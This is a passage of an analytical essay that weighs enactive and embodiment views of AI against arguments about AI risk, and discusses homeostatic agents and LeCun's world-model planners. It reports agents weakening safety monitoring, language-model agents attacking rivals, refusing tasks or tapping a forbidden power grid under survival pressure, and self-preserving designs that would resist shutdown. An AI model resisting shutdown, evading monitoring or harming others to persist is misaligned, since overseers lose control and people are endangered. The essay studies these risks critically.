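In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) approach the question of aims from engineering. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and he and Rafiee want AI researchers to take more from the enactive tradition, particularly four concepts. Experience is continual interaction with the world, rather than learning once from a fixed dataset. Action–perception inseparability means that an agent perceives partly by acting, as people do when they tilt their heads to make out a sound. Autonomy is the self-maintenance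 that Di Paolo and others describe, along with the standards that arise from it. Embodiment means that the body determines what an agent can notice, so a ledge looks climbable only to something that can climb.

Some proponents of this view assess autonomy by asking whether a system can judge how well it is doing and where its standard of success comes from. A network that learns from labelled examples can't judge its own answers, because only the labels show whether they are right. A classical planner like Shakey's can check whether its goal conditions hold, but usually only as a yes or no. A controller that keeps a machine on a set path measures its error continuously, but only the error at that moment.

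A reinforcement learning system goes further by learning to estimate the total reward that will follow from its actions. This total is usually written Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is slightly below one, so later rewards count for less. The system can therefore learn that a move was good because of what happened fifty steps later. But someone else still chose the reward function, as with the labels, the goal or the path. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that no existing method gives a system standards that arise from its own organisation.

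They also hold that language models can't evaluate their own outputs without an outside signal. This understates what today's agents can do. An agent that writes a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and rewrites the program depends on an outside signal, but it gets that signal itself, as an animal does by tasting something. The point about standards still holds, since a person asked for the program.

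But a standard set from outside doesn't make a machine safe. Russell's main worry is that people will give a capable machine the wrong objective. Self-maintenance doesn't make a machine dangerous by itself, either. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest battery state, hardware integrity or learned competence as candidates. If battery state is enough, a robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its dock already maintains itself to some degree, and it poses very little danger.

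### Mitchell's argument that intelligence comes as a package

The premise about competence comes mainly from Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that lead people to expect too much of AI too soon. The last is that intelligence is all in the brain. Her evidence against it includes findings that the brain structures responsible for thinking are richly connected to those for sensing and moving, and that people understand many abstract ideas through physical metaphors.

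She then used this argument against two thought experiments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal", and imagines a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. Russell imagines a climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of people. Mitchell objected that both machines are supposed to be superintelligent, with all the speed and precision of a computer, yet lack basic common sense. She argued that in people, intelligence is closely connected to common sense, emotions, desires and a sense of self, and she doubted that anyone could separate them.

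That is more cautious than the premise, which needs them to be inseparable. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarizes one of her talks with a still weaker claim, that intelligence is hard to understand unless one views the brain as embodied and situated in an environment. This is good advice for studying people, but it doesn't rule out a competent machine with no body.

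Readers on alignment forums replied that human embodiment shows at most that a body is one route to intelligence, and perhaps that other routes are harder. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a LessWrong post, argues that if the body does some of our thinking, a machine might need 2, 10 or even 100 times more computing power to compensate, which would matter little in the long run. This treats the body as extra hardware, which is not what most embodiment researchers mean. The post's discussion gives a better answer to Mitchell's use of the idea against Bostrom. It describes a chess program that looks far ahead but protects its pawns at all costs instead of its king, and so pursues a silly aim with great skill. Emotions and a strong sense of self would not necessarily make a machine safer either, since some very dangerous people have both.

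In her conclusion, Mitchell describes common sense as a vast amount of knowledge about the world, together with the ability to use it to recognise situations, make predictions and guide actions. A system could meet this description without caring about people. Bostrom's machine has no concern for the owners of the world's steel, but it would need common sense of this kind, because it could hardly take over the supply without a good idea of how they would react.

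Mitchell does have a point about literal-mindedness, though. Today's language models learned from human writing and usually understand what people mean by a request. When asked how to lower carbon dioxide, they don't interpret the question as allowing murder. Developers have not built the machine described in the thought experiments, which misses what any child would understand. But a system that understands an instruction may not keep to it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

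### Predicting a traffic light

In *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue more specifically that learning without acting leaves out a kind of knowledge. They imagine coloured lights on a wall that go green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red. Anyone can predict that green comes next, but it takes a different kind of knowledge to see that a traffic light outside is producing the colours, or what would change them. They claim that no amount of prediction from observations can supply this knowledge, which people develop through their own and others' goal-directed actions. Rafiee and Sutton apply the example to video generators, which they say may continue the sequence perfectly but lack the knowledge needed when the light breaks or somebody has to stop the traffic.

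Seeing that someone has taken an action can support different predictions from taking it oneself, and statisticians have a notation for the difference. At a crossing with a button, P(change | press) is the probability that the light changes given that someone has pressed the button. P(change | do(press)) is the probability that it changes if one intervenes to press the button, regardless of what else is happening. Suppose the button is disconnected, but impatient people tend to press it just before the light is due to change. A log might show a change within five seconds of 80% of presses, although the light changes in only 10% of five-second periods overall. A system trained on the log would be right to predict a change after a press, but it would be wrong to infer that pressing helps. Someone who pressed at random moments would see a change within five seconds about 10% of the time and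 conclude that the button does nothing.

A system that only watches can badly misjudge what causes what. It needs a way to intervene, but a living body is only one way to do so. A commenter on the LessWrong review wrote that a body is valuable because it lets a learner compare what happens when its hands do one thing with what happens when they do another, or nothing, while everything else stays the same. The commenter thought an accurate simulation might work instead.

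In software, such comparisons are easy to make. An agent can undo one change to a program, run it again and see whether the fault comes back. Some agents are now very good at choosing what to try. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn reported in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5, when designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them on eight open-ended AI research tasks, used its experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. Goddu and colleagues might say that Claude is still a tool, as a map is, and that the knowledge belongs to the people who use it. But a map doesn't choose experiments, and if a tool can choose them this well, knowing that it is a tool no longer helps us much to predict what it can bring about.

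### What systems without bodies achieved in 2026

The evidence against the premise about competence is strongest in mathematics. By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Many other results in computer science relied on this assumption. Anthropic's model found the core algorithm with no human input.

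Anthropic announced in October that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. An earlier proof of this general kind, for the core of one operating system, took about twenty person-years.

Barandiaran and Almendros had left open whether a system could complete long tasks automatically without genuine agency. They worried that small errors would build up, and imagined an automated cook who is 98% accurate and still leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. Errors do build up when nobody corrects them. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a fifty-step job succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. But at 99.9% per step the figure is 95%, and a system that checks its work and fixes its errors can do better than its per-step accuracy suggests. The results of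 2026 show that systems that fail the enactive test can complete very long tasks.

Physical skill has come more slowly. Robot arms still bump into things even with safety constraints built into their movements, and Waymo's cars have had trouble in construction zones. Embodied theorists would expect difficulty roughly here, since a robot has to deal with friction, weight and people who step in its way, and written text holds little of what people learn by gripping things. They didn't expect machines to manage research mathematics before physical tasks. Clark had singled out reasoning about distant or abstract things as hard for a creature that merely responds to what is in front of it, and systems without bodies now excel at such reasoning.

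An enactivist can reply that the models depend on bodies indirectly, because they learned from text written by people, who have bodies. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the training text as a kind of body and call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". They may well be right about where the competence came from. But the argument relies on inferring that a machine is incompetent from its lack of a body, and that inference fails if the machine can acquire competence from human writing.

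*Large Models of What?* (2024), an enactivist paper, identifies embodiment, participation and precariousness as key features of human language, and argues that all three are likely to be incompatible in principle with the current design of language models. Tom Froese, who has long worked in the enactivist tradition, sees the models' success as a problem for it. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, he argues that either language models can make sense of things in their own right without a living body, or their kind of linguistic competence never required sense-making. Both possibilities undermine a premise of the view that systems without a living body are not the agents that risk arguments assume. If the models do make sense of things, having a point of view doesn't require a living body, and if they don't, a system can be highly competent without a point of view.

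### Having stakes and producing outcomes

The phrase "aims of its own" conflates two properties. A system has stakes of its own if things can go well or badly for the system itself, as they can for the bacterium. A system reliably produces an outcome if its actions bring about much the same result from many starting points and despite many disturbances. A strong chess program reliably wins against many different lines of play, although it has no stakes of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros would call the program's play an operation rather than an action, because its makers defined the end state. But if an agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital loses them whether the deletion is classed as an operation or an action.

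Few risk arguments require a system to have anything at stake for itself. The clearest exception is the argument about revolt, in which a system adopts its own standards and turns against the people it serves. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that language models' lack of autonomy may be a safety feature, since a system that can create its own norms is also "open to revolt". The enactive analysis gives some reason to think that today's models won't turn on people out of something like a bacterium's interest in survival. It would be less reassuring about future systems that engineers had built to maintain themselves.

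Bostrom's and Russell's arguments assume only that a system reliably produces outcomes. People gave Bostrom's paperclip machine its aim and told Russell's climate system what to restore. The same is true of the claim that "AI systems exhibiting power-seeking behavior pose a major existential risk to humanity", which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses to illustrate one meaning of "risk". The claim concerns what systems do, and a system could acquire money, access and computing power because they help with almost any task, whether or not it enjoys having them. These arguments do require the system to keep producing its outcome when people try to stop it. A language model that loses track of its task halfway through is less of a threat for that reason, not because it lacks a metabolism.

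Misuse requires even less of the machine, because a person supplies the aim and may do the planning as well. One danger that Barandiaran and Almendros describe is worse because the machine has nothing at stake. Powerful people have always depended on soldiers, clerks and engineers who could disobey. Automata that do the same work remove that check, because a system with no interests has no grievance that could make it refuse.

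Overseers can act without first settling whether a system is an agent. *Precautionary Reasoning and AI Survival Strategies* recommends treating a system as an agent in governance if wrongly denying its agency would do more harm than wrongly ascribing it. If the first mistake is twenty times as harmful as the second, a simple comparison of expected harm favors treating the system as an agent once the probability that it is one exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Somebody who is 90% sure that the enactivists are right would therefore still have to take precautions. For most of the dangers above, though, an overseer can skip this calculation and test how reliably the system produces an outcome when circumstances change or people get in its way.

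The absence of stakes may even be a reason for concern. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, reads machine learning through Martin Heidegger, the philosopher on whom Dreyfus drew, and grants that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers could achieve. Shakeri argues that machines lack Care, which is roughly the way a person's own existence matters to that person. Without Care, a system has no basis of its own for questioning whether it should be optimising at all. Language models object to some requests and refuse others, but Shakeri could answer that training produced this behaviour too. If this diagnosis is correct, it fits the paperclip machine well, because nothing in that machine would lead it to question whether to make more paperclips.

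## The view that AI is unsafe because it lacks bodily self-regulation

Some neuroscientists agree with the enactivists that today's models have nothing at stake, but conclude that this makes the models more dangerous. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Neuron*, April 2026), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues argue that a living body restrains what a person does, and that multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, have no equivalent restraint.

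Bodily signals can make people more careful, as when an exhausted driver pulls over or someone who feels ice underfoot slows down. In UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, lead author Akila Kadambi calls the body "a kind of built-in safety system" that registers depletion, uncertainty and threats to survival. Her co-author Marco Iacoboni adds that a model without internal costs has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors".

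Training does penalize overconfidence. A language model that gives the correct next word a probability *p* receives a penalty of −ln *p*, which is 0.7 when *p* is 50% and 4.6 when *p* is 1%. But that penalty usually stops when training does, so Iacoboni is right about a model in use. Bodies can also drive people to do harm, as when hunger leads someone to steal. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) cites research showing that scarcity often makes people behave less ethically, so the body seems to work best as a safety system when its needs are met.

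### Internal and external embodiment

Kadambi and colleagues distinguish external from internal embodiment. External embodiment is interaction with the world, as when a robot arm opens a cabinet. Internal embodiment is the continuous monitoring and regulation of one's own internal state, as when the human body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. They think AI researchers have worked almost entirely on external embodiment. By these definitions, a humanoid robot may have only external embodiment, while a language model in a data centre could in principle have internal embodiment without limbs.

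They propose giving models lasting internal variables, such as energy, thermal stress and arousal, that would change over time and alter the models' rewards. The variables need not copy human biology. UCLA Health's article mentions uncertainty, processing load and confidence as candidates.

They also propose three kinds of test. One would put a model in a simulation where its energy or temperature fluctuates, and measure whether it keeps them stable by resting or finding food, even when this conflicts with its task. Another would link the internal states of several agents and check whether they help each other. The third would test self-monitoring, which is hard to measure well because a model can play a role or criticise its previous answer without estimating any internal state.

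### The point-light test

The paper's best-known evidence comes from vision. A point-light display shows about a dozen dots on the joints of a human body. When the dots move, people immediately see somebody walking or dancing, and they can often recognise a figure from a single frame if its limbs are extended.

Kadambi and colleagues gave several models a single still frame of this kind. Gemini 2.0 mistook it for a constellation, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro were much better at recognising a body. They then rotated the image by 20 degrees, which disrupted recognition in all three models they tried: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

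Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), much of the same team, ran a larger test with moving figures in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*. They made 228 clips from recorded human movement, 158 showing one person and 70 showing two people interacting. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, received eight consecutive frames from each clip and chose among three descriptions. Two human participants scored about 93% on the one-person clips. The models scored between 29% and 41% when naming the action and up to 46% when naming the intention.

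Guessing would score 33% on average, and usually between 26% and 41% with 158 clips, so the scores for naming actions are hard to tell from guesses. At 30 frames a second, eight frames would also cover only about a quarter of a second, which is too short to see much of somebody mopping a floor. The researchers list the small number of frames among the likely causes, along with the models' lack of any built-in expectation of a skeleton.

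UCLA Health's article instead attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience. But it also reports that even newborns, who have never walked, recognise the dots as human. An inborn expectation about how bodies look and move would explain this better, and engineers could build one into a network without giving the network anything to regulate. The later Gemini models also improved on the upright figure, although they have no metabolism.

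The experiment is a poor measure of self-regulation. A blind person can't see the dots but still regulates their temperature, and a motion-tracking program can find the joints without regulating anything. The failures can show that a model doesn't perceive people reliably, which matters if it controls a robot near them. They also fit Wang and Xu's finding that vision-language models are bad at recognising contact. But the remedy is better perception or a separate sensor. Kadambi and colleagues expect more training and better designs to fix such errors, and say that the models would still lack bodily experience, so their safety argument has to hold without the evidence from this experiment.

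### Machines with something to lose

Antonio Damasio, a co-author of the Neuron paper, had proposed such machines some years earlier. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argued that an intelligent agent should have a "meta-goal of self-preservation". They modelled this on homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep their internal conditions within survivable limits. They suggested building robots from soft, sensor-filled materials so that the robots could detect and repair cuts in their skin. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their hope that such a robot's basic goals and values would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed".

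In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) say they believe that language models confabulate because they don't care about the truth, and that agents would learn its value if they gave priority to their own continued existence and their bonds with people. These agents could operate in software or a telephone network as well as in a robot. Paolo and colleagues accept that people would still have to oversee the agents, but think adjusting an agent's goals would be easier than editing a language model's training data.

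One of their examples makes this look optimistic. They consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models, since these systems learn from constant interaction with people and survive only if they hold people's attention. They see this as a more natural route to alignment, though they admit that such systems can feed addiction. But a system whose survival depends on attention is under pressure to keep people scrolling when they would rather stop.

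### How an internal variable changes behaviour

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out the mathematics to explain how animals learn. An animal has several regulated variables *h*ᵢ, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point *h*ᵢ*. Its drive is its overall distance from those set points:

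D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive grows. An action's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive, D(before) − D(after).

If a robot regulates only its battery charge, with a set point of 80%, and *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, then the drive is the square of the gap between the charge and the set point. At 50% the gap is 30 and the drive is 900. Charging to 60% reduces the drive to 400, for a reward of 500. Charging from 70% to 80% gives a reward of only 100, and continuing to 90% gives a reward of −100. The robot will therefore leave a moderately rewarding job to recharge when its battery is low, but not when it is nearly full. A designer who prefers a range to a single set point can make the drive zero throughout that range, for example from 60% to 80%.

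A robot that keeps its battery at 80% doesn't gain from endless charge, whereas Bostrom's paperclip machine always gains from one more paperclip. This limit is attractive for safety, but it applies to the battery level and not to what the robot may do to secure it. A robot whose goal includes being at 80% next month has some reason to collect spare batteries and guard the socket.

Keramati and Gutkin also show why future rewards must count for less than immediate ones. If all rewards count equally, they add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever happens in between. A robot that nearly runs flat and then recharges gets as much reward as one that stays charged. With discounting, the behaviour that maximises reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations. The learning can be model-free, so a machine could learn to protect itself without an explicit world model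 or a plan that an overseer could find.

### The off switch

The main objection to this view is that a machine built to preserve itself by protecting its own internal variables has a reason, for as long as it runs, to stop people from switching it off or altering it. The robot in Stuart Russell's example, which is told to fetch coffee, has such a reason only until it has delivered the coffee.

Whether such a machine would object to being switched off depends largely on how its designers score being off. It has no reason to object if its drive is zero when inactive, since switching it off ends all its deviations, but it has strong reason to if being off counts as the worst state. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), also co-authored by Damasio, proposes something close to the second option. It argues that agents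 should be "mortal", meaning that they can enter states from which they can never act again and must work to avoid them. It also proposes that agents maximise empowerment, which is roughly the variety of future states they can bring about. Someone else's control of the off switch reduces an agent's empowerment.

Some proponents of this view expect agents with bodily self-regulation to be safer partly because such agents would avoid irreversible actions. An agent that wants to keep its options open will open a jar by removing the lid, which is easy to undo, rather than by breaking the jar. But these proponents also describe the agent's own end as infinitely irreversible, so the same caution would lead the agent to avoid permanent shutdown most of all.

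Experiments with language models suggest that the worry is realistic. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents in a simulated world where they lost energy at every step and died when it ran out. The agents were not told to survive. In one test, two agents had little energy left and no way to get more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when its prompt described the situation as a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy. In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the path led through lethal poison. Three of the eight models always complied in both conditions.

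An agent that refuses to cross the poison is disobedient, but it might do well on the first test that Kadambi and colleagues propose, which rewards keeping its internal state stable when doing so conflicts with its task. Refusing may be sensible for an expensive robot, but it would be less welcome in a rescue robot that people bought to take risks in their place.

### The defenders' reply

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares priorities with people. Man and Damasio thought self-preserving robots would be safe if they also had empathy, and proposed that they follow two rules, to feel good and to feel empathy.

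Everything then depends on where the empathy comes from. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested this with two simulated agents, only one of which had food. It could eat the food or pass it to its partner, and the run ended if either went hungry for too long. An agent that regulated only its own energy rarely shared. Letting it see that its partner was hungry made no difference. It shared reliably only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

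D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner).

More complex simulations, in which the agents could move around, gave the same result. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this work in support, but it fits poorly with their hope that care will grow out of shared vulnerability, because vulnerability produced no care in these simulations until someone wrote care into the formula. Designers still have to choose whose states count, how to measure them and how much weight to give them, which are much the same choices they face with any other objective.

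The weight the machine gives to the person's drive also affects whether it accepts being shut down. With a weight of 0.5, if a shutdown would add 900 to the machine's own drive, it would accept the shutdown only if staying on would add more than 1,800 to the person's. A larger weight would lower this threshold, but a machine that responds to measured distress can also reduce its drive by interfering with the measurement.

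### Regulating uncertainty instead

It seems safer for an AI system to regulate its uncertainty than its survival. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports a proposal in *Neuron* that models should defer an answer or look for more information when they are unsure. Paolo and colleagues likewise suggest that uncertainty should prompt an agent to ask people for help. Neither rule refers to the system's survival, and a system has no uncertainty to regulate when it is switched off.

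Suppose a mistake is 20 times as bad as interrupting a person with a question. The system should then ask whenever it puts its chance of being wrong above 5%. Using uncertainty to trigger questions in this way gives the system no reason to resist shutdown. But the rule depends on an accurate estimate. A system that puts its chance of error at 2% when it is really 20% will never ask. The questions can also overwhelm the people who have to answer them, as happened when Waymo's cars followed a similar rule during the San Francisco power cut.

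The problem partly returns if the system tries to keep its uncertainty low over the long run. Paolo and colleagues draw on active inference, a theory in which agents reduce surprise either by improving their predictions or by changing their surroundings to match them. People are hard to predict, especially if they might retrain the system, so the system could reduce its uncertainty by keeping them out of the way. It could also avoid unfamiliar tasks or ignore evidence that it was wrong. Designers can avoid most of these problems by using uncertainty only to decide when the system should stop and ask.

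### Evidence that self-regulation makes systems safer

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Mohammadi and Yavari, in which four copies of a language model had to survive 13 turns on a limited power supply. The agents could draw power from a shared battery or from a forbidden grid, which the prompt said supplied hospitals and homes. Scarcity substantially increased use of the grid in nearly half of the 11 models tested, although all four agents could have survived even the hardest version by sharing the battery equally.

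The researchers then added a "guilt" variable, which rose when an agent tapped the grid, and a "satisfaction" variable, which rose mainly when it helped another agent. Once either variable passed a threshold, the agent's prompt included a description of the feeling. This reduced tapping by up to 54%, a substantial effect, though a plain reminder of the rule might have worked as well. The result supports only part of the case for self-regulation, because the variables that helped tracked how the agent treated others, while pressure on the variable that tracked its own survival made many models behave worse.

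Experiments that put language models under survival pressure have had mixed results. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) describes five small language models that lost energy for every word fragment they generated and were deactivated if they ran out. When prompted to maximise the group's energy, some gave energy to revive others, and were occasionally deactivated as a result. The models rarely sabotaged each other, even when the researchers added a way to do so that used little energy. By contrast, *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes models taking risky actions when they managed a company's finances and faced dismissal if it kept losing money.

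All of these results come from simulations, and in the language-model experiments the "body" was a number in a prompt. The results show that internal variables can change how an agent treats others, for better or worse. None of the experiments tested whether a self-regulating agent would let a person switch it off.

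## The view that safe systems need an explicit world model

Brooks wants people to put limits around systems that have no world model, but Yann LeCun thinks the missing model is the danger and wants to give them one. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". His company has raised more than $1 billion to develop systems that can make these predictions.

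LeCun criticizes the current practice of fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model further on chosen examples to make it helpful and teach it what to refuse. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says that developers can fine-tune for the common questions, but that a long tail of rarer ones always remains, and on those a system that seemed smart suddenly looks stupid. If training covers 99.9% of what people ask, an assistant that receives a billion prompts a day still gets a million that its training didn't cover.

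LeCun's argument was about competence, but it also applies to safety to some extent. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. However, a model doesn't necessarily fail on prompts outside its training set. Fine-tuned models refuse plenty of harmful requests that nobody thought to include. The argument does show that developers can't vouch for a model's behaviour on such prompts, which may be reason enough for concern if the system can do serious damage.

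For years, LeCun has called in his slides for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024), and he has a particular design in mind.

### Choosing among predicted futures

He calls it objective-driven AI. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, contrasts it with systems that go straight from the current state to an action, which is how he thinks language-model agents work. An objective-driven system chooses its actions as follows:

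1. An encoder turns what the system observes into a representation of the present state, ŝ₀.
2. For each candidate sequence of actions, the world model *f* predicts the next state, then the one after that, and so on.
3. A task cost *C* measures how far the final predicted state is from what the user wanted.
4. Guardrails *g* check the predicted states for danger.
5. The system carries out the sequence with the lowest task cost among those that pass.

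As a constrained minimisation, the system looks for the actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ that

minimise C(ŝₙ), subject to ŝₜ₊₁ = f(ŝₜ, aₜ) and gⱼ(ŝₜ) ≤ 0 for every guardrail *j* and every step *t*.

For example, a household robot has to carry a pan of boiling water to the sink while a toddler sits on the kitchen floor. The task cost is the time in seconds until the pan is in the sink. The only guardrail is that the pan must stay at least a metre from any person, so g = 1 − d, where *d* is the distance in metres from the pan to the nearest person.

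| Plan | Task cost | Predicted distance from the child at three points on the way | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight across | 8 | 1.6 m, 0.4 m, 1.5 m | No |
| Go round the table | 12 | 1.8 m, 1.2 m, 1.5 m | Yes |
| Wait until a parent takes the child out, then go straight across | 40 | over 3 m throughout | Yes |

The direct route is the shortest and ends in a good state, but along it the pan passes 40 cm from the child. This is why LeCun (2023) applies the guardrails to the whole predicted trajectory. The robot therefore rejects the direct route and goes round the table.

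A real planner can't list every possible plan, so it searches for good ones using gradients or tree search. LeCun describes the scheme as identical to model predictive control, an established engineering method. Such a controller usually carries out only the first part of its plan before it looks again and replans, which partly answers Agre and Chapman's objection that a plan stops working once the bee wanders off. The model can also produce a range of plausible predictions, and the planner can prepare for the worst of them. If the toddler might crawl half a metre towards the robot's path, the route round the table could bring the pan within 0.7 m of the child, so the robot has to wait.

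LeCun calls guardrails both "constraints" and "costs", but the two can lead to different plans. If the planner adds a guardrail cost to the task cost, it can choose a dangerous plan because it is quick. With a penalty of 5 for each metre by which a plan breaks the limit, the direct route scores 8 + 5 × 0.6 = 11, so the planner prefers it to the safe route, which scores 12. The penalty has to exceed about 6.7 per metre for the planner to choose the safe route. A strict constraint prevents this problem, but it leaves the robot without any permitted plan if the toddler is already holding on to its leg.

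With this design, an overseer could read the guardrail, change it from 1 m to 1.5 m without retraining anything, and look up why the robot rejected a route.

### Searching for good plans and finding bad predictions

All of this depends on accurate predictions. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a robot whose internal state loses the location of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the robot may have too little time to stop. In the kitchen, the same thing happens if the toddler is behind the table when the robot plans. The guardrail approves the direct route because there is no child in the predicted states it checks. A safety filter with its own range sensor could catch the mistake because it doesn't rely on the same prediction.

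The problem is worse than the model's ordinary error rate suggests because, as Wang and colleagues note, optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, of which 200 are unsafe but score better than any safe one, and its guardrail check wrongly passes 1% of unsafe plans. A plan picked at random would be both unsafe and approved only 0.2% of the time. But if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 200 passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the planner will then choose an unsafe plan because it scores better. Errors on similar plans are usually correlated, which would lower this figure. On the other hand, a planner that follows gradients can move directly towards plans that the check wrongly passes, instead of finding them by random sampling.

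Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor guide to safety, at least when testers measure it on ordinary situations and the planner looks for unusual ones. One defence in the survey, MOPO, subtracts a penalty from an action's predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain about the result. This helps if the model tends to be uncertain where it is wrong, but it doesn't help with a child the camera never saw.

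LeCun also wants systems to estimate how reliable their predictions are, but for a different purpose. He told Manyika that a system should take an action whose outcome is uncertain, observe the result and correct its model, as infants do when they throw toys off a highchair. This is a good way to learn about gravity, but a robot shouldn't learn about boiling water this way. Designers would have to limit these experiments to simulations and other places where mistakes do no harm, and the robot's model would be least reliable about the situations they had kept it out of.

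World models also face the long-tail problem, because they learn from a limited set of recordings. LeCun can reply that physical regularities carry over to new cases better than answers to questions do. A model that has learned how liquids spill doesn't need to have seen this particular pan. But he concedes in the same conversation that living things are much harder to predict than inanimate ones, and most of the guardrails people care about concern living things.

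### Harm in the model's terms

The kitchen guardrail was easy to write because the example assumed that the state included the child's position. LeCun's world models don't store positions in that form. He favours a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns an abstract representation of a scene and predicts only how that representation will change. It can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, which is why he says a world model should not be a simulator or a video generator.

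The representation is a long list of numbers, none of which has to stand for "child". To apply the guardrail, engineers would probably have to train another network to estimate from those numbers how far away the child is. That network would learn from labelled examples and do well on common scenes but be less reliable on rare ones, the same weakness LeCun criticises in fine-tuning.

The representation may also lack information that the guardrail needs. Wang and colleagues observe that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a way that determines which action is safe. A JEPA can learn to ignore unpredictable details such as swirling steam, but the steam may be the only visible sign that the water is hot.

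In a 2022 paper, LeCun proposed to place an agent's basic drives in a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" module, which computes a single number for the agent's discomfort from its present or predicted state. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes the proposal and argues that it leaves such a problem unsolved. Because the module is hard-wired, training can't corrupt it, but it also can't correct the designers' mistakes there. The designers still have to express everything they care about as a number, which is harder for deceit or an unfair dismissal than for distance.

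### How well robots plan with learned models

Robots can already plan with learned world models, within limits. One planner in LeCun's slides, DINO-WM, encodes pictures of the present scene and the desired one, then searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to the desired scene. Researchers at Meta, where LeCun then worked, used a similar method in V-JEPA 2 (Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the paper's abstract). They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach it what an arm's movements do. Arms in two laboratories could then pick up and place objects, although the model had no data from those laboratories and no training on the task.

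Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% for picking and placing unfamiliar objects. People had to supply pictures of intermediate stages, such as the object in the gripper, and the planner took about 16 seconds per action. That is much faster than the one to five minutes that Brooks gave for the early robots, and 62 hours is very little robot data. But an arm that fails at least one time in five is not reliable enough to handle boiling water safely.

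These planners also lack the guardrail costs that are supposed to make them safe. LeCun's general diagram of objective-driven AI includes these costs at each step, but his diagram of the DINO-WM planner has only the distance to the target. The robot results are therefore evidence that planning with a learned model works, but they do not test the safety claim. AMI Labs lists industrial control, robotics and healthcare among its intended applications and promises agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails", but for now this is a stated aim.

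Other robots use a world model only in training, where it generates simulated experience for them to practise on. Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting policy may then run without the model, although it can retain the model's biases. An overseer of such a robot has no predicted trajectory to check. Overseers therefore need to know whether a robot uses its world model before acting, as well as whether it has one.

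### Proofs about a model

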